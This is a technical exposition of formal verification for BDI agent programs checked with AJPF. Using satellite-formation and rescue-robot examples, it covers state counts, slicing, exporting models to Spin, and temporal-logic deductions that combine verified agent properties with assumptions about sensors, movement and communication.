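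The study reports four checks. The combinations in the table follow from the published inputs, and the states are those of the product.

| Property | Percepts supplied | Combinations | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and execution succeed, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position | `close_to` and `get_close_to`, for the middle position | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| If execution succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is in position, or it never believes it has a plan | the same | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
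| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken | the same, plus faults and fuel lines for x, y and z | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If planning, execution and changing fuel lines all succeed, and no break is irreparable, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position | the same as in the first check, plus faults and the fuel line for x | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

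Adding faults in all three thrusters multiplied the combinations by 64 and the states by about 500. Each state took between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds to produce. Dennis and colleagues attribute the variation to the agent's reasoning rules, which make some states slower to compute. They ran these checks in the early 2010s on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory, so the times are a poor guide to current machines. The growth in states is more informative because it does not depend on the hardware. Dennis reports that checking a separate example, a cruise-control agent whose four percepts also have 16 combinations, produced 4,906 states and took 32 minutes 17 seconds.

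The last check in the table covers only faults in thruster x. Dennis and colleagues tried to include the corresponding assumptions for y and z, but the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time, so they removed faults in y and z from the inputs.

#### Errors that testing had missed

The researchers had already tested the satellite program before they model-checked it. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware failures at chosen points. In the laboratory, people pushed the physical satellites off course. Model checking still exposed cases that the program did not handle, in which information changed very quickly. The researchers added plans for these cases, including the following two (`[perform]` marks a goal that the agent drops once it has carried out a plan for it):

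```
+broken(X) : { B aborted(thruster_failure) } <- -fixed(X);

+broken(X) : { B repairable(X,Y), B fixed(X),
               ~B aborted(thruster_failure) } <-
    -fixed(X),
    +!abort(thruster_failure) [perform];
```

The first plan applies when a thruster breaks after the agent has aborted its manoeuvre. The second makes the agent abort when a thruster it has repaired reports another fault. The unstructured environment produces such sequences automatically, whereas a tester would have to think of them in advance.

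The first plan deletes a belief but takes no action, so under the rule about actions, the percepts cannot change again on that run until the agent does something else. AJPF may therefore never check the case where another thruster fault arrives while the satellite is waiting for instructions after an abort.

#### An assumption about the agent itself

The assumption that no break is irreparable has the formula

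NoIrreparableBreaks(x): □(B broken(x) ⇒ □¬B aborted(thruster_failure)).

`aborted` is not a percept, although the name suggests a fact about the thruster. The agent adds this belief itself when it follows its plan for aborting. The formula is therefore an assumption that the agent never aborts because of a thruster failure once it believes that x is broken, and data about thrusters could not establish this.

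Suppose a programmer made the agent abort after every break, even when the second fuel line was available. On each run with a break, the agent would come to believe `aborted(thruster_failure)`. The assumption would then be false, so AJPF would not count the run as a violation, and the faulty agent would pass the fourth check.

An assumption about the world would restrict the percepts instead. It could require that thruster x breaks at most once, and only while using its first fuel line. The percept operator P can express both conditions. AJPF would then have to show that the agent does not abort under these conditions, which is what an engineer would want to verify.

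PlanExecutionSucceeds has a milder form of the same problem. The agent itself adds `in_position(middle)` after it receives the percept `close_to(middle)`. If the programmer forgot the line that adds this belief, the assumption would be false on every run where the agent executed a plan, and the first check would still succeed. Replacing `in_position(middle)` with `close_to(middle)` in the assumption would expose the mistake. In general, an assumption about the environment should mention only percepts, messages and the agent's actions.

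The printed code contains another possible trap. Its rule for deciding whether a thruster is repairable tests a belief called `thruster_line`, while the listed percept is `thruster_bank_line`. This may be a slip in the published version only. If the checked program had the same mismatch, no thruster would ever count as repairable, every break would lead to an abort, and NoIrreparableBreaks would excuse all those runs. An engineer can test for this by asking AJPF to prove that the agent never changes the fuel line,

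□¬A(ag1, perf(change_line(x))).

This check should fail. Its counterexample would be a run on which the agent does carry out a repair.

### Reducing the cost

An early comparison shows what takes up the time in model checking an agent program. The 2011 account of AJPF includes a program in which two robots collect and burn rubbish on a 5 by 5 grid. Earlier work had checked one property of an AgentSpeak version with Spin and with Java PathFinder. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the program in Gwendolen and checked the same property with AJPF.

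| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 s |
| Java PathFinder, earlier system | 236,946 | 18 h |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 h |

AJPF explored about a fourteenth as many states as Spin but took about 500 times as long, so it is slow mainly because of the time it takes to produce each state. The gap between the two systems based on Java PathFinder is harder to interpret, because Java PathFinder itself had become faster in the meantime.

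The number of states also depends on the property being checked. For a single program with three agents bidding for a task, properties that required something to happen once needed between 79 and 152 states, while properties that required an eventual response to every occurrence of some event needed 281 and 294.

#### Slicing

Property-based slicing reduces the program before the search begins. The slicer first finds the plans that can change the beliefs, goals and actions in the formula. It then finds whatever can affect the triggers and guards of those plans, continues until it finds nothing new, and deletes the rest.

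For example, the satellite agent has a plan that informs the leader of the formation once the agent believes `maintaining(middle)`. The plan cannot affect whether ◇B maintaining(middle) is true, because the agent already has the belief when the plan starts. A slicer could therefore remove the plan for the first check in the satellite study. The slicer could also remove any percept that the remaining program never uses, and each percept removed halves the number of combinations. Removing percepts by hand to save time doesn't guarantee that the result covers them, but with slicing it would, because the slicer has established that they make no difference.

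The action operator A(ag, f) refers to the agent's last action, so a plan that performs a different action can make it false. If percepts change only when the agent acts, any action can also bring new percepts. A slicer that failed to account for either effect could change the verification result.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues adapted slicing to agent programs in *Property-based Slicing for Agent Verification* (2009). Dennis and colleagues were still working on adding it to the Agent Infrastructure Layer in 2011, according to the satellite study.

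#### Exporting the model

Another approach generates the states separately from checking the property. AJPF runs the program once through all its possible executions and writes out the labelled graph. A faster model checker then checks each property on the graph. The idea came from Hunter and colleagues, who used Java PathFinder to generate Spin models from programs in the agent language Brahms. Dennis and colleagues extended it to the languages AJPF supports, and to properties about beliefs, goals and intentions.

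The translation is simple because AJPF already holds the graph on its ordinary virtual machine. It switches off its own temporal algorithm but continues to record the truth values. Each numbered state becomes a label in Promela, Spin's input language, followed by its truth values and its transitions. For the faulty stop-or-follow-path agent, the state with both percepts might look like this:

```
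state5:
    atomic { b_obstacle = true; a_stop = false };
    if
    :: goto state2    /* no percepts, last action follow */
    :: goto state3    /* obstacle only, last action stop */
    :: goto state4    /* path only, last action follow */
    :: goto state5    /* both percepts, last action follow */
    fi;
```

Exporting saves the most time when several properties need checking with the same inputs, because AJPF normally reruns the program for each one. In the satellite study, two safety checks of the formation's lead agent had identical inputs, and each produced 1,563 states and took 10 minutes 53 seconds. If nearly all of that time went into running the program, exporting the graph once would have almost halved the total. At the speed in the rubbish-collection example, about 5,000 states a second, Spin could search a graph of this size in less than a second.

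Exporting may be slower for a single property. When AJPF checks ◇p itself, it can stop exploring a path as soon as p is true, but a graph that will be used for other properties has to include everything that happens afterwards. Slicing for a particular property is difficult for the same reason. The engineer also has to decide in advance which beliefs, goals and actions to record, because checking a later property that mentions an unrecorded one requires running AJPF again.

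The exported graph is also one step further from the program. Dennis and colleagues don't think this affects the correctness of the results much, because AJPF's own algorithm already works on the same kind of graph. But it matters for certification, where an authority may require separate evidence that AJPF and Spin are each reliable, and possibly that they are reliable together. The process from code to result is still automatic, so nobody has to build a model by hand.

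Other model checkers offer speed and can check a wider range of properties. Dennis and colleagues have investigated exports to NuSMV, which can check statements about branching futures, and to PRISM, which calculates probabilities. The trace-inclusion argument is not enough to support branching-time and probabilistic results. NuSMV might show that the satellite can always reach its position by some route, but that route may not exist in the real environment. PRISM's results depend on the probabilities the engineer assigns to the percepts in place of an unrestricted choice.

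## Deducing facts about the world from the agent's verified behaviour

AJPF can show what an agent believes and which actions it takes. To conclude that the rescue robot finds a trapped person, or that a satellite reaches its place in a formation, an engineer has to add statements about the world. Dennis and colleagues combine the two with a short rule:

from System ⊨ φ, System ⊨ ψ and ⊨ (φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ ξ, conclude System ⊨ ξ.

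Here φ is the property AJPF has verified, ψ is an assumption about the world, and ξ is the conclusion. No system is written to the left of the implication, so it must be true of every sequence of states, including those no robot could produce. A theorem prover can therefore check it without the agent program.

The rule is sound because its premises make ξ true of every run of the whole system. The states in a run contain facts such as `at(robot,2,2)` as well as the agent's beliefs, but φ mentions only beliefs and actions, so the other facts do not affect whether it is true. φ is true of every run because AJPF's modelled environment allows every input the real one can supply. ψ is true by assumption, and the implication is true of every sequence of states, so ξ is true as well. If nobody has established ψ, the rule gives only System ⊨ ψ ⇒ ξ.

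### The rescue robot's proof

The aim is to show that the robot finds the human, meaning that at some moment the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. Let `together` stand for "the robot and the human are in the same square". On the 3 by 3 grid this is a disjunction of nine parts, beginning (at(human,0,0) ∧ at(robot,0,0)) ∨ (at(human,0,1) ∧ at(robot,0,1)). The conclusion is then

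◇(B human ∧ together).

The proof has four premises:

| Premise | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search | (□¬B human) ⇒ ◇B at(x,y) for every square (x,y) | model checking |
| Sensors | □(B human ⇔ together) | assumption |
| Movement | □(B at(x,y) ⇔ at(robot,x,y)) for every square (x,y) | assumption |
| Stationary human | □at(human,x,y) for some square (x,y) | assumption |

It runs as follows.

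1. Take any run on which all four premises are true, and let (a,b) be the square where the human stays.
2. Either the robot believes at some moment that it sees the human, or it never does.
3. Suppose it does, at moment i. By the sensor premise, the robot and the human are together at i, so B human ∧ together is true at i and the conclusion holds.
4. Suppose it never does. Then □¬B human is true, and by the search premise there is a moment j at which the robot believes it is at (a,b).
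5. By the movement premise, the robot really is at (a,b) at moment j.
6. The human is there too, so the two are together at j.
7. By the sensor premise, the robot believes at j that it sees the human. This contradicts the supposition in step 4, so only the case in step 3 is possible.

The proof uses the sensor premise in both directions. Step 3 relies on the sensor never giving a false alarm, and step 7 relies on it never missing a human in the robot's square. The proof uses the movement premise in only one direction, from the belief to the fact.

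That direction is a problem because the printed program adds the belief `at(X1,Y1)` before the robot moves, so the movement premise is false while the robot is travelling. A weaker premise that allows time for the journey would support the same conclusion.

The seven steps of the deduction do not depend on the number of squares, so they work for a finite grid of any size. But AJPF established the search premise only for a 3 by 3 grid, so an engineer with a larger grid would have to run the model checker again.

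### The same proof in the Logics Workbench

Dennis and colleagues also proved the theorem automatically with the Logics Workbench, an interactive system for several logics that users could reach through a web page. They loaded its module for propositional linear temporal logic, which writes `G` for □, `F` for ◇, `~` for "not", `&` for "and" and `v` for "or". Shortened with dots, their input is:

```
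load(pltl);
mc_thm := G ~bh -> (F ba00 & F ba01 & ... & F ba22);
found_human := bh & ((ah00 & ar00) v ... v (ah22 & ar22));
correct_sensors := G (bh <-> ((ah00 & ar00) v ... v (ah22 & ar22)));
correct_movement := G (ba00 <-> ar00) & ... & G (ba22 <-> ar22);
cond := G ah00 v G ah01 v ... v G ah22;
provable((mc_thm & correct_sensors & correct_movement & cond)
         -> F found_human);
```

The atom `bh` stands for B human, `ba00` for B at(0,0), `ah00` for at(human,0,0) and `ar00` for at(robot,0,0). There are 28 atoms, one for seeing the human and three for each square. A 10 by 10 grid would need 301. The command `provable` tests whether a formula is true of every sequence of truth values for these atoms.

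The input contains no geometric constraints, so it allows the robot to be in two squares at once or to jump across the grid. The theorem is stronger because it doesn't depend on such constraints. When a proof fails, however, the counterexample may be a physically impossible sequence. The engineer can then add the missing constraint, such as `G ~(ar00 & ar01)`, and try again.

### A human who moves

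Dennis and colleagues point out that the proof fails without the assumption that the human stays still. A specific run shows how. Suppose the engineer assumes only that the human is always somewhere on the grid:

| Moment | Robot | Human | B human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (1,0) | false |
| 1 | (0,1) | (1,0) | false |
| 2 | (0,2) | (0,0) | false |
| 3 | (1,0) | (0,0) | false |
| 4 to 8 | (1,1), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | (0,0) | false |
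| 9 onwards | off the grid | (0,0) | false |

The robot can miss the human even if its beliefs about its position are always correct. This can happen if the human takes a single step into a square the robot has already checked. The search premise is still true, because the robot visits all nine squares. The sensor premise is also true, because the robot and the human are never in the same square and the robot never reports a human. The robot then concludes that the area is empty and leaves.

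In the prover's notation, the original assumption is `G ah00 v G ah01 v ... v G ah22`, which fixes one square for the whole run. The weaker assumption is `G (ah00 v ah01 v ... v ah22)`, which allows a different square at every moment. The formulas differ only in the position of `G`, but only the original supports the conclusion.

### Where the □ belongs

The position of □ also matters in the search premise. In the prover input, `G` applies only to `~bh`, the left-hand side of the implication. The formula that Dennis and colleagues print puts the whole implication inside □, probably by mistake. A successful rescue is a counterexample to the printed formula. Suppose the robot starts at (0,0), where it sees nobody, then moves to (0,1), sees the human, reports the find and stops searching. At the first moment the robot does not believe it sees a human, so the printed formula requires it to visit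 all nine squares, but it visits only two. The prover's version is true of the same run because □¬B human is false.

The theorem prover cannot reveal this mistake. The printed formula implies the correct one, since □¬B human includes the first moment, so the prover will derive `F found_human` from either. AJPF would reveal the mistake by rejecting the printed formula. But if AJPF verifies the weaker, correct formula and someone types the stronger, printed one into the prover, the deduction rests on a premise that the program does not satisfy. An engineer can guard against this by proving that the formula AJPF checked implies the premise used in the deduction. Here `mc_thm` does not imply the printed formula, so the proof would fail and expose the mismatch.

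The printed formula would be a sensible requirement for a robot that keeps patrolling until it sees someone. It could find a person who wanders about but eventually stays at (a,b), written ◇□at(human,a,b). If the robot had not seen the person before they settled there, it would visit (a,b) again afterwards, and its sensor would report them. The original robot searches only once, so it cannot guarantee this.

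A missing □ can make an assumption useless. For the satellite, Dennis and colleagues suggest adding a statement that the position sensors are correct:

B maintaining(middle) ⇒ in_position(ag1, middle).

As printed, this assumption concerns only the first moment of a run. The satellite has not yet formed the belief then, so the implication is true even if the sensors never work. The deduction needs □ in front of the whole implication, so that the assumption applies at every moment. Then, if the agent believes `maintaining(middle)` at some moment, the satellite is in position at that moment.

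### Belief formulas as atoms

Although the proof about the rescue robot concerns beliefs, the prover needed only temporal logic. In the input, `bh` is an ordinary atom with no built-in connection to any other, so every connection the proof uses comes from a premise.

Treating belief formulas as atoms is safe because a formula that is true of every sequence of truth values for its atoms is also true of every real run. Each belief formula has some truth value at every moment of a run, so the run supplies one of those sequences. However, the prover may fail to prove a formula that is true of all agents whose beliefs obey certain laws, because its rules don't include those laws.

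Engelfriet, Jonker and Treur applied the same idea earlier to agents with several layers of components, in *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Temporal Multi-Epistemic Logic*. They give every component separate operators for what it knows at its input, internally and at its output. Temporal formulas use formulas with these operators as atoms. In their example, one agent can see only the bottom of an object and another only its side. An agent that learns that the bottom is a circle and the side view is a square can conclude that the object is a cylinder. The object-classification component has a rule for this inference, and the temporal part of the proof covers when information reaches the component and when its conclusion leaves.

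### When a proof needs laws of belief

Some arguments depend on how one belief relates to another. Suppose we have proved that the rescue robot believes each of the nine squares is empty, and must now show that it believes `area_empty`. The prover treats these ten beliefs as unrelated atoms, even though the connection is obvious to a person.

Logics of belief supply such connections through general laws. The most common system is KD45, named after its four laws. Logics of knowledge add a fifth, T, which makes everything known true. AJPF treats a belief as a query to the agent program, so the laws may fail:

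| Law | Formula | For an agent checked with AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under implication (K) | (B p ∧ B(p ⇒ q)) ⇒ B q | depends on the agent's rules and inference procedure |
| Consistency (D) | ¬(B p ∧ B¬p) | not guaranteed |
| Positive introspection (4) | B p ⇒ B B p | AJPF cannot express B B p |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬B p ⇒ B¬B p | AJPF cannot express B¬B p |
| Truth (T) | B p ⇒ p | false whenever the agent is mistaken |

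Using these laws without justification can hide a fault. For example, a faulty leader might assign satellite `ag1` to both the left and the middle position. An engineer reasoning in KD45 might add the plausible premise that the leader believes no satellite can have two positions. By closure, a leader that believed both assignments would also believe a contradiction, which the consistency law rules out. The prover would conclude that the leader never believes both, and would "prove" the safety property without reference to the program, even though the faulty leader's belief store contains both assignments.

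It is safer to use only the instance of a law that the proof needs, and to verify it as a property of the program. For the empty area, that is

□((B empty(0,0) ∧ … ∧ B empty(2,2)) ⇒ B area_empty).

AJPF's property language can express this formula. If the check succeeds, the engineer adds the formula to the premises, and temporal logic is sufficient again. The corresponding instance for consistency is that the leader never believes `position(ag1,left)` and `position(ag1,middle)` at the same time.

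The truth law should be used with particular caution because it turns assumptions about sensors into laws of logic. If the rescue robot's beliefs counted as knowledge, the proof would not need to assume that the robot is at (2,2) whenever it believes it is, or that its sensor gives no false alarms. The proof would be shorter, but its list of assumptions would leave out two ways a real robot can fail.

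Introspection and nested belief matter when an agent reasons about its own beliefs or another agent's. The rescue robot does a little of this, since its rule for `area_empty` tests whether it lacks the belief that a square is empty. The interpreter handles that test, and the proof uses only the result. Programmers can also replace a nested belief with a flat one. For example, the searching robot stores `sent(lifter, human(X,Y))` and does not represent what the lifting robot believes. A logic with nested operators is needed if the requirement itself is nested, for instance that one robot never believes another has received a warning when the other hasn't.

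### Provers for time and belief

The two main kinds of proof method for such requirements, resolution and tableau, both start by assuming that the theorem is false. Resolution rewrites the negated theorem as a set of clauses, then combines clauses that contain opposite statements until it reaches a contradiction. A tableau method tries to build a run on which the negated theorem is true, and the theorem holds if every attempt fails. A failed tableau proof is often more useful to an engineer than a failed resolution proof, because it produces a countermodel, which is a run on which the theorem is false.

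The choice of logic matters more here than the choice of proof method. *A resolution-based proof method for temporal logics of knowledge and belief* defines two linear-time logics, KLₙ for knowledge and BLₙ for belief. Dixon, Fisher and Wooldridge (1998), in *Resolution for temporal logics of knowledge*, prove their system for knowledge correct and extend it to several agents. They illustrate the extension with the muddy children puzzle, in which each child works out whether its own forehead is muddy from what the other children evidently do not know. Wooldridge, Dixon and Fisher (1998) present a corresponding tableau method in *A Tableau-Based Proof Method for Temporal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*.

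A logic of knowledge is suitable when the designer wants to assume that what an agent knows is true. *Temporal Logics of Knowledge and their Applications in Security*, by Dixon, Fernández Gago and colleagues, uses one to specify authentication protocols and applies a resolution prover to them. A logic of belief is more suitable for an agent with unreliable sensors. *Clausal resolution in a logic of rational agency* (Dixon, Fisher and Bolotov, 2002) combines KD45 belief with branching time, in which a formula can express that something is possible on some future path. AJPF only verifies that properties hold on every run, so a deduction about possible futures would need premises from another tool.

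Dixon, Fisher and Konev, in *Taming the Complexity of Temporal Epistemic Reasoning*, describe the complexity of these temporal logics of knowledge as potentially prohibitive. They propose a restricted logic built on sets of statements, where exactly one statement in each set is true at any time. The robot's position has this form, with one statement for each square. Nine independent statements would have 512 combinations of truth values, but a robot that is always in exactly one square has only nine possible positions, or ten if it can also be off the grid.

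A prover's laws may also include assumptions about how knowledge changes over time, such as whether agents remember everything they have observed. The rescue robot remembers which squares are empty but not the order in which it searched them, so a law of perfect memory would be wrong for it. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* combines 16 sets of assumptions about the underlying system with 6 languages to give 96 logics. For some of these, no set of axioms and rules can prove every valid formula.

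### Keeping default reasoning out of the proof

The rescue robot treats missing information as a negative answer, so it can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The engineer's proof must not work this way. If the prover did, it would take `ah22` to be false whenever no premise asserted it, and might conclude that nobody was on the grid. Ordinary temporal logic doesn't assume that an unmentioned atom is either true or false, so adding a premise can produce new conclusions but never cancel an old one.

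Whether proofs about separate components can be combined depends on the proof relation. Engelfriet and colleagues distinguish two ways to prove each component's properties: from its own description and the properties of its subcomponents, or from the full description of everything below it. They show that if the first way succeeds, the second does too, provided the proof relation is reflexive and transitive. It is reflexive if any set of premises proves each of its own members. It is transitive if, whenever T proves U and U proves W, T also proves W. Classical proof has both properties. Transitivity fails for reasoning that assumes nothing changes unless a rule changes it, so a chain of separately correct proofs can lead to a conclusion that the whole system does not support.

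An engineer may still want to assume that beliefs persist, for example that a square the robot has marked as empty stays marked. Engelfriet and colleagues show how to turn such a default into an explicit formula. In simplified form, an agent believes p now if and only if

- some rule makes it believe p now, or
- it believed p at the previous moment and no rule now makes p false or unknown.

The rest of the proof can then use classical logic alone, with this formula as a premise. The formula must account for every rule that affects p, so Engelfriet and colleagues require all those rules to be in one component. Otherwise each component yields its own "if and only if" formula for p, and these formulas could contradict each other. For example, if one component adds p and another has no rule for adding it, the first component's formula makes p true and the second's may make it false.

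If the proof needs only one case of persistence, the engineer can use AJPF to verify it directly, for instance □(B empty(0,0) ⇒ □B empty(0,0)).

### Two places for an assumption

An engineer can put an assumption in the formula that AJPF checks or add it later in the deduction. Dennis and colleagues do both. In the satellite study, the formula contains the assumptions that planning and plan execution succeed, which a separate proof about the control system can then establish. For the rescue robot, they add the assumptions about its sensors and wheels only in the deduction.

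Putting an assumption in the checked formula requires less thought, because AJPF works out how the assumption and the program interact, but it makes the automaton larger. For an assumption of the form □(p ⇒ ◇q), the automaton has to track whether p has occurred without q yet following, which can double its number of states. The last single-satellite check had four assumptions, which gave up to 16 combinations to track. Adding the corresponding assumptions for the other two thrusters would have made eight, with up to 256 combinations, and Dennis and colleagues could not build that automaton in a reasonable time.

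In the same study, such assumptions may have slowed model checking. Checking the formation's lead agent with four of them took 18 minutes 6 seconds and produced 1,381 states. The two safety checks with the same inputs and no assumptions took about 11 minutes each, although they produced more states. The longer check also tested a belief that the leader has to derive with reasoning rules, which may explain part of the difference.

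To move the assumptions into the deduction, the engineer needs properties of the agent that hold without them. The satellite's printed code suggests three for the case without thruster faults:

- ◇A query(get_close_to(middle, P)): the agent eventually requests a plan.
- □(B have_plan(middle, plan) ⇒ ◇A perf(execute(plan))): when it has a plan, it executes it.
- □(B in_position(middle) ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)): when it believes it is in position, it comes to believe it is maintaining that position.

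PlanningSucceeds supplies the missing step from the request to having a plan, and PlanExecutionSucceeds supplies the one from executing the plan to the agent believing it is in position. Repeatedly inferring ◇q from ◇p and □(p ⇒ ◇q) then gives ◇B maintaining(middle), the same conclusion AJPF reached in a single check.

The three properties have small automata, and AJPF could verify them on one exported graph. They also remain valid when the assumptions change. If engineers replace PlanningSucceeds with a weaker assumption, they only have to repair the deduction, whereas they would have to rerun the model checker on a formula that contains the assumption. A stronger assumption is harmless in either case because it implies the original. Finding the intermediate properties is difficult, however, and a chain this simple may not exist in a program with repairs and aborted manoeuvres.

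Some assumptions can only be made in the deduction. The environment that AJPF used for the rescue robot supplies the percept `human` at random and doesn't represent where the human is, so `at(human,2,2)` has no meaning there. An engineer could add positions, but AJPF would then check the agent against a more detailed model of the world, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

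If no run satisfies φ ∧ ψ, the implication (φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ ξ is true for every ξ. The prover will then confirm any conclusion, including two that contradict each other.

A reasonable-looking change can cause this. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the rescue robot does with a dead sensor and adds `G ~bh` to the four premises without removing `correct_sensors`. Steps 4 to 7 of the proof show that these five statements cannot all be true. The prover will therefore prove both that the robot finds the human and that it never does.

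The published premises provide a second example. The rescue program starts with no belief about the robot's position. If the robot starts at (0,0), both `ar00` and `~ba00` are true at the first moment. But the movement premise makes `ba00` and `ar00` equivalent at every moment, so adding these two true statements to the premises causes a contradiction. The original proof doesn't use the implication from the fact to the belief, so it can drop that half of the movement premise to avoid the contradiction.

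The basic test is to ask the prover to refute the premises:

```
provable(~(mc_thm & correct_sensors & correct_movement & cond));
```

An attempt to derive a contradiction from the premises should fail. The commands that Dennis and colleagues publish do not include this test, but their four premises pass it because at least one run satisfies them all. In that run, the robot and the human stay at (0,0) forever, and the robot believes that it is there and that it sees the human.

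The robot does no searching in that run. To find one in which it does, we can replace the test with `provable((mc_thm & correct_sensors & correct_movement & cond) -> bh)`, which checks whether the premises force the robot to see the human immediately. This check also fails, as it should, because the robot can start at (0,0) with the human at (0,1) and move to (0,1) next.

Another check is to remove one premise at a time and try the proof again. If it still succeeds, the premise was unnecessary or the remaining ones contradict each other. For the rescue robot, each removal allows a different failure:

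- Without the search premise, the robot can stay in one corner.
- Without the sensor premise, it can pass through the human's square and notice nothing.
- Without the movement premise, its wheels can jam while its beliefs about its position keep changing.
- Without the last premise, the human can step into a square the robot has already checked.

Passing these tests shows that some sequence of states satisfies the premises, but the agent program may be unable to produce it. When the assumptions are inside the checked formula, AJPF can test this as well. For the satellite, the engineer asks it to prove

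¬(PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds).

The check should fail, with a counterexample on which both assumptions are true. Even that run may be uninformative, because an agent that never requests or executes a plan satisfies both assumptions trivially. A stricter test is to ask AJPF to prove that, under the two assumptions, the agent never executes a plan:

(PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds) ⇒ □¬A perf(execute(plan)).

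If this check succeeds, the assumptions exclude every run on which the satellite carries out a plan. If it fails, the counterexample is a run on which the agent executes a plan and both assumptions hold.

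## Combining proofs about several agents

When engineers verify a single agent, they treat every message from outside as part of an unpredictable environment. If the sender is another verified agent, they can prove some of what they would otherwise have to assume.

### A searcher and a lifter

When the rescue robot finds a person, it sends the person's position to a second robot that can lift rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked each robot separately, with percepts and messages arriving at random. They then combined the two results with an assumption about the radio link. In the table, `s` is the searcher and `l` is the lifter. `sent` and `rec` stand for sending and receiving the message `human(x,y)`, and `free` means the human is free.

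| Premise | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | □(B<sub>s</sub> found ⇒ ◇B<sub>s</sub> sent) | model checking |
| Delivery | □(B<sub>s</sub> sent ⇒ ◇B<sub>l</sub> rec) | assumption |
| Lifter | □(B<sub>l</sub> rec ⇒ ◇B<sub>l</sub> free) | model checking |

The conclusion is □(B<sub>s</sub> found ⇒ ◇B<sub>l</sub> free). To prove it, take any run on which the premises are true and any moment i at which the searcher believes `found`.

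1. By the searcher premise, there is a moment j ≥ i at which the searcher believes it has sent the message.
2. By the delivery premise, there is a moment k ≥ j at which the lifter believes it has received the message.
3. By the lifter premise, there is a moment m ≥ k at which the lifter believes the human is free.

AJPF could also check the conclusion directly by running both robots together and including the delivery assumption in the formula. Dennis and colleagues point out that checking the robots separately requires a smaller automaton and a smaller search.

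The theorem prover confirms the deduction, but the published input has only one atom for sending and one for receiving, and neither specifies the square named in the message. If the atoms mean "some position", a garbled message that sends the lifter to the wrong square still satisfies the delivery premise. The lifter may then move some rubble there and conclude that the human is free. Writing the delivery premise separately for each of the nine squares excludes this case.

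The delivery premise is also stronger than it looks. The searcher stores `sent` as a belief and the printed code doesn't delete it, so the premise requires, at every later moment, that the lifter will believe `rec` then or afterwards. A lifter that keeps its record of the message satisfies this, but if it deleted each message after reading it, a single successful delivery would not be enough. The weaker assumption ◇B<sub>s</sub> sent ⇒ ◇B<sub>l</sub> rec avoids the problem and still proves ◇B<sub>s</sub> found ⇒ ◇B<sub>l</sub> free.

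Ideally the two robots would guarantee ◇B<sub>l</sub> free without the condition that the searcher has found someone. The earlier proof about the searcher is almost enough to show this, since it establishes that the robot eventually sees a human who stays still. The argument also needs □(B<sub>s</sub> human ⇒ ◇B<sub>s</sub> found), which Dennis and colleagues do not list among their checks. This property could fail in a random environment if the percept `human` appears while the robot is partway through its plan for moving on and disappears before the robot chooses its next plan. The engineer would then have to assume that the percept lasts long enough.

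### How long the area must stay clear

A second version of the lifter doesn't conclude that the human is free just because it has moved some rubble. It keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. Its first two plans for freeing the human are:

```
+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), ~B at(X,Y), ~B clear } <-
    move_to(X,Y), +at(X,Y);

+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear } <-
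    lift(rubble);
```

A third plan lifts the human if the robot is at the right square and believes `clear`. Once the robot believes it has the human, a fourth plan adds the belief `free(human)`.

No check of the program can show that this robot succeeds, because the sensors may never report `clear`. Dennis and colleagues therefore verified that a lifter that believes a human is at (x,y) eventually intends to free the human or believes it has done so. To get from the intention to success, they add the assumption

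□(I<sub>l</sub> free(human) ⇒ ◇B<sub>l</sub> clear).

For the printed program, this assumption is too weak in two ways.

The sensors can report `clear` too early, while the lifter is still on open ground. The first two plans then don't apply because the lifter believes `clear`, and the third doesn't apply because the lifter is in the wrong square. The lifter stays where it is for as long as the report lasts. If the report lasts forever, the lifter never selects a plan, so it never forms the intention and the assumption is trivially true. The verified property about intentions would also fail on this run, so the checked program or its environment probably differed from the printed version.

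The `clear` report can also be too brief for the robot to detect. As long as the lifter intends to free the human, the assumption guarantees that `clear` will appear again. But the robot tests for `clear` only when it chooses a plan. If `clear` appears and disappears during each lift, the robot keeps lifting rubble forever.

Simply requiring the belief to persist would solve only the second problem. Two assumptions together deal with both:

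- □(B<sub>l</sub> clear ⇒ B<sub>l</sub> at(x,y)): the robot never believes `clear` before it reaches the human's square.
- □(B<sub>l</sub> at(x,y) ⇒ ◇□B<sub>l</sub> clear): once it is there, it eventually believes `clear` and never stops.

The first becomes unnecessary if the programmer removes `~B clear` from the guard of the first plan, so that the robot travels to the square whatever its sensors report on the way. The second is stronger than necessary, because the area only has to stay clear until the robot has lifted the human.

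The published result for this lifter also starts from receiving `found`, whereas the searcher sends `human(X,Y)`, and it has no □ around the conclusion. An engineer has to correct both problems before adding the result to the chain.

### The satellite leader and its followers

The satellite study has the same structure but more agents. A leader assigns positions to four satellites, tells them which formation to assume, and waits for each to report that it is maintaining its position. Dennis and colleagues checked the leader and one follower, `ag1`. They left thruster failure out of all these checks.

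| Agent | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | If all satellites respond, it eventually believes they are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader | It never believes it has assigned `ag1` to two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader | It never believes it has assigned both `ag1` and another satellite to the left position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Follower | If planning and execution succeed, then whenever it is assuming the line and its position is the middle, it eventually believes it has reported to the leader | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
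| Follower | It reports only if it believes it is maintaining its assigned position, the middle | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader, changing formation | If all satellites respond, it eventually believes they are in a square | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader, changing formation | If all satellites respond, then whenever it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

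The leader's only inputs were `maintaining` messages from the four satellites. The follower could receive `close_to(middle)`, a plan for reaching the middle, and messages to assume or drop the line formation. "All satellites respond" stands for one assumption per satellite. For `ag1` and the line, it is

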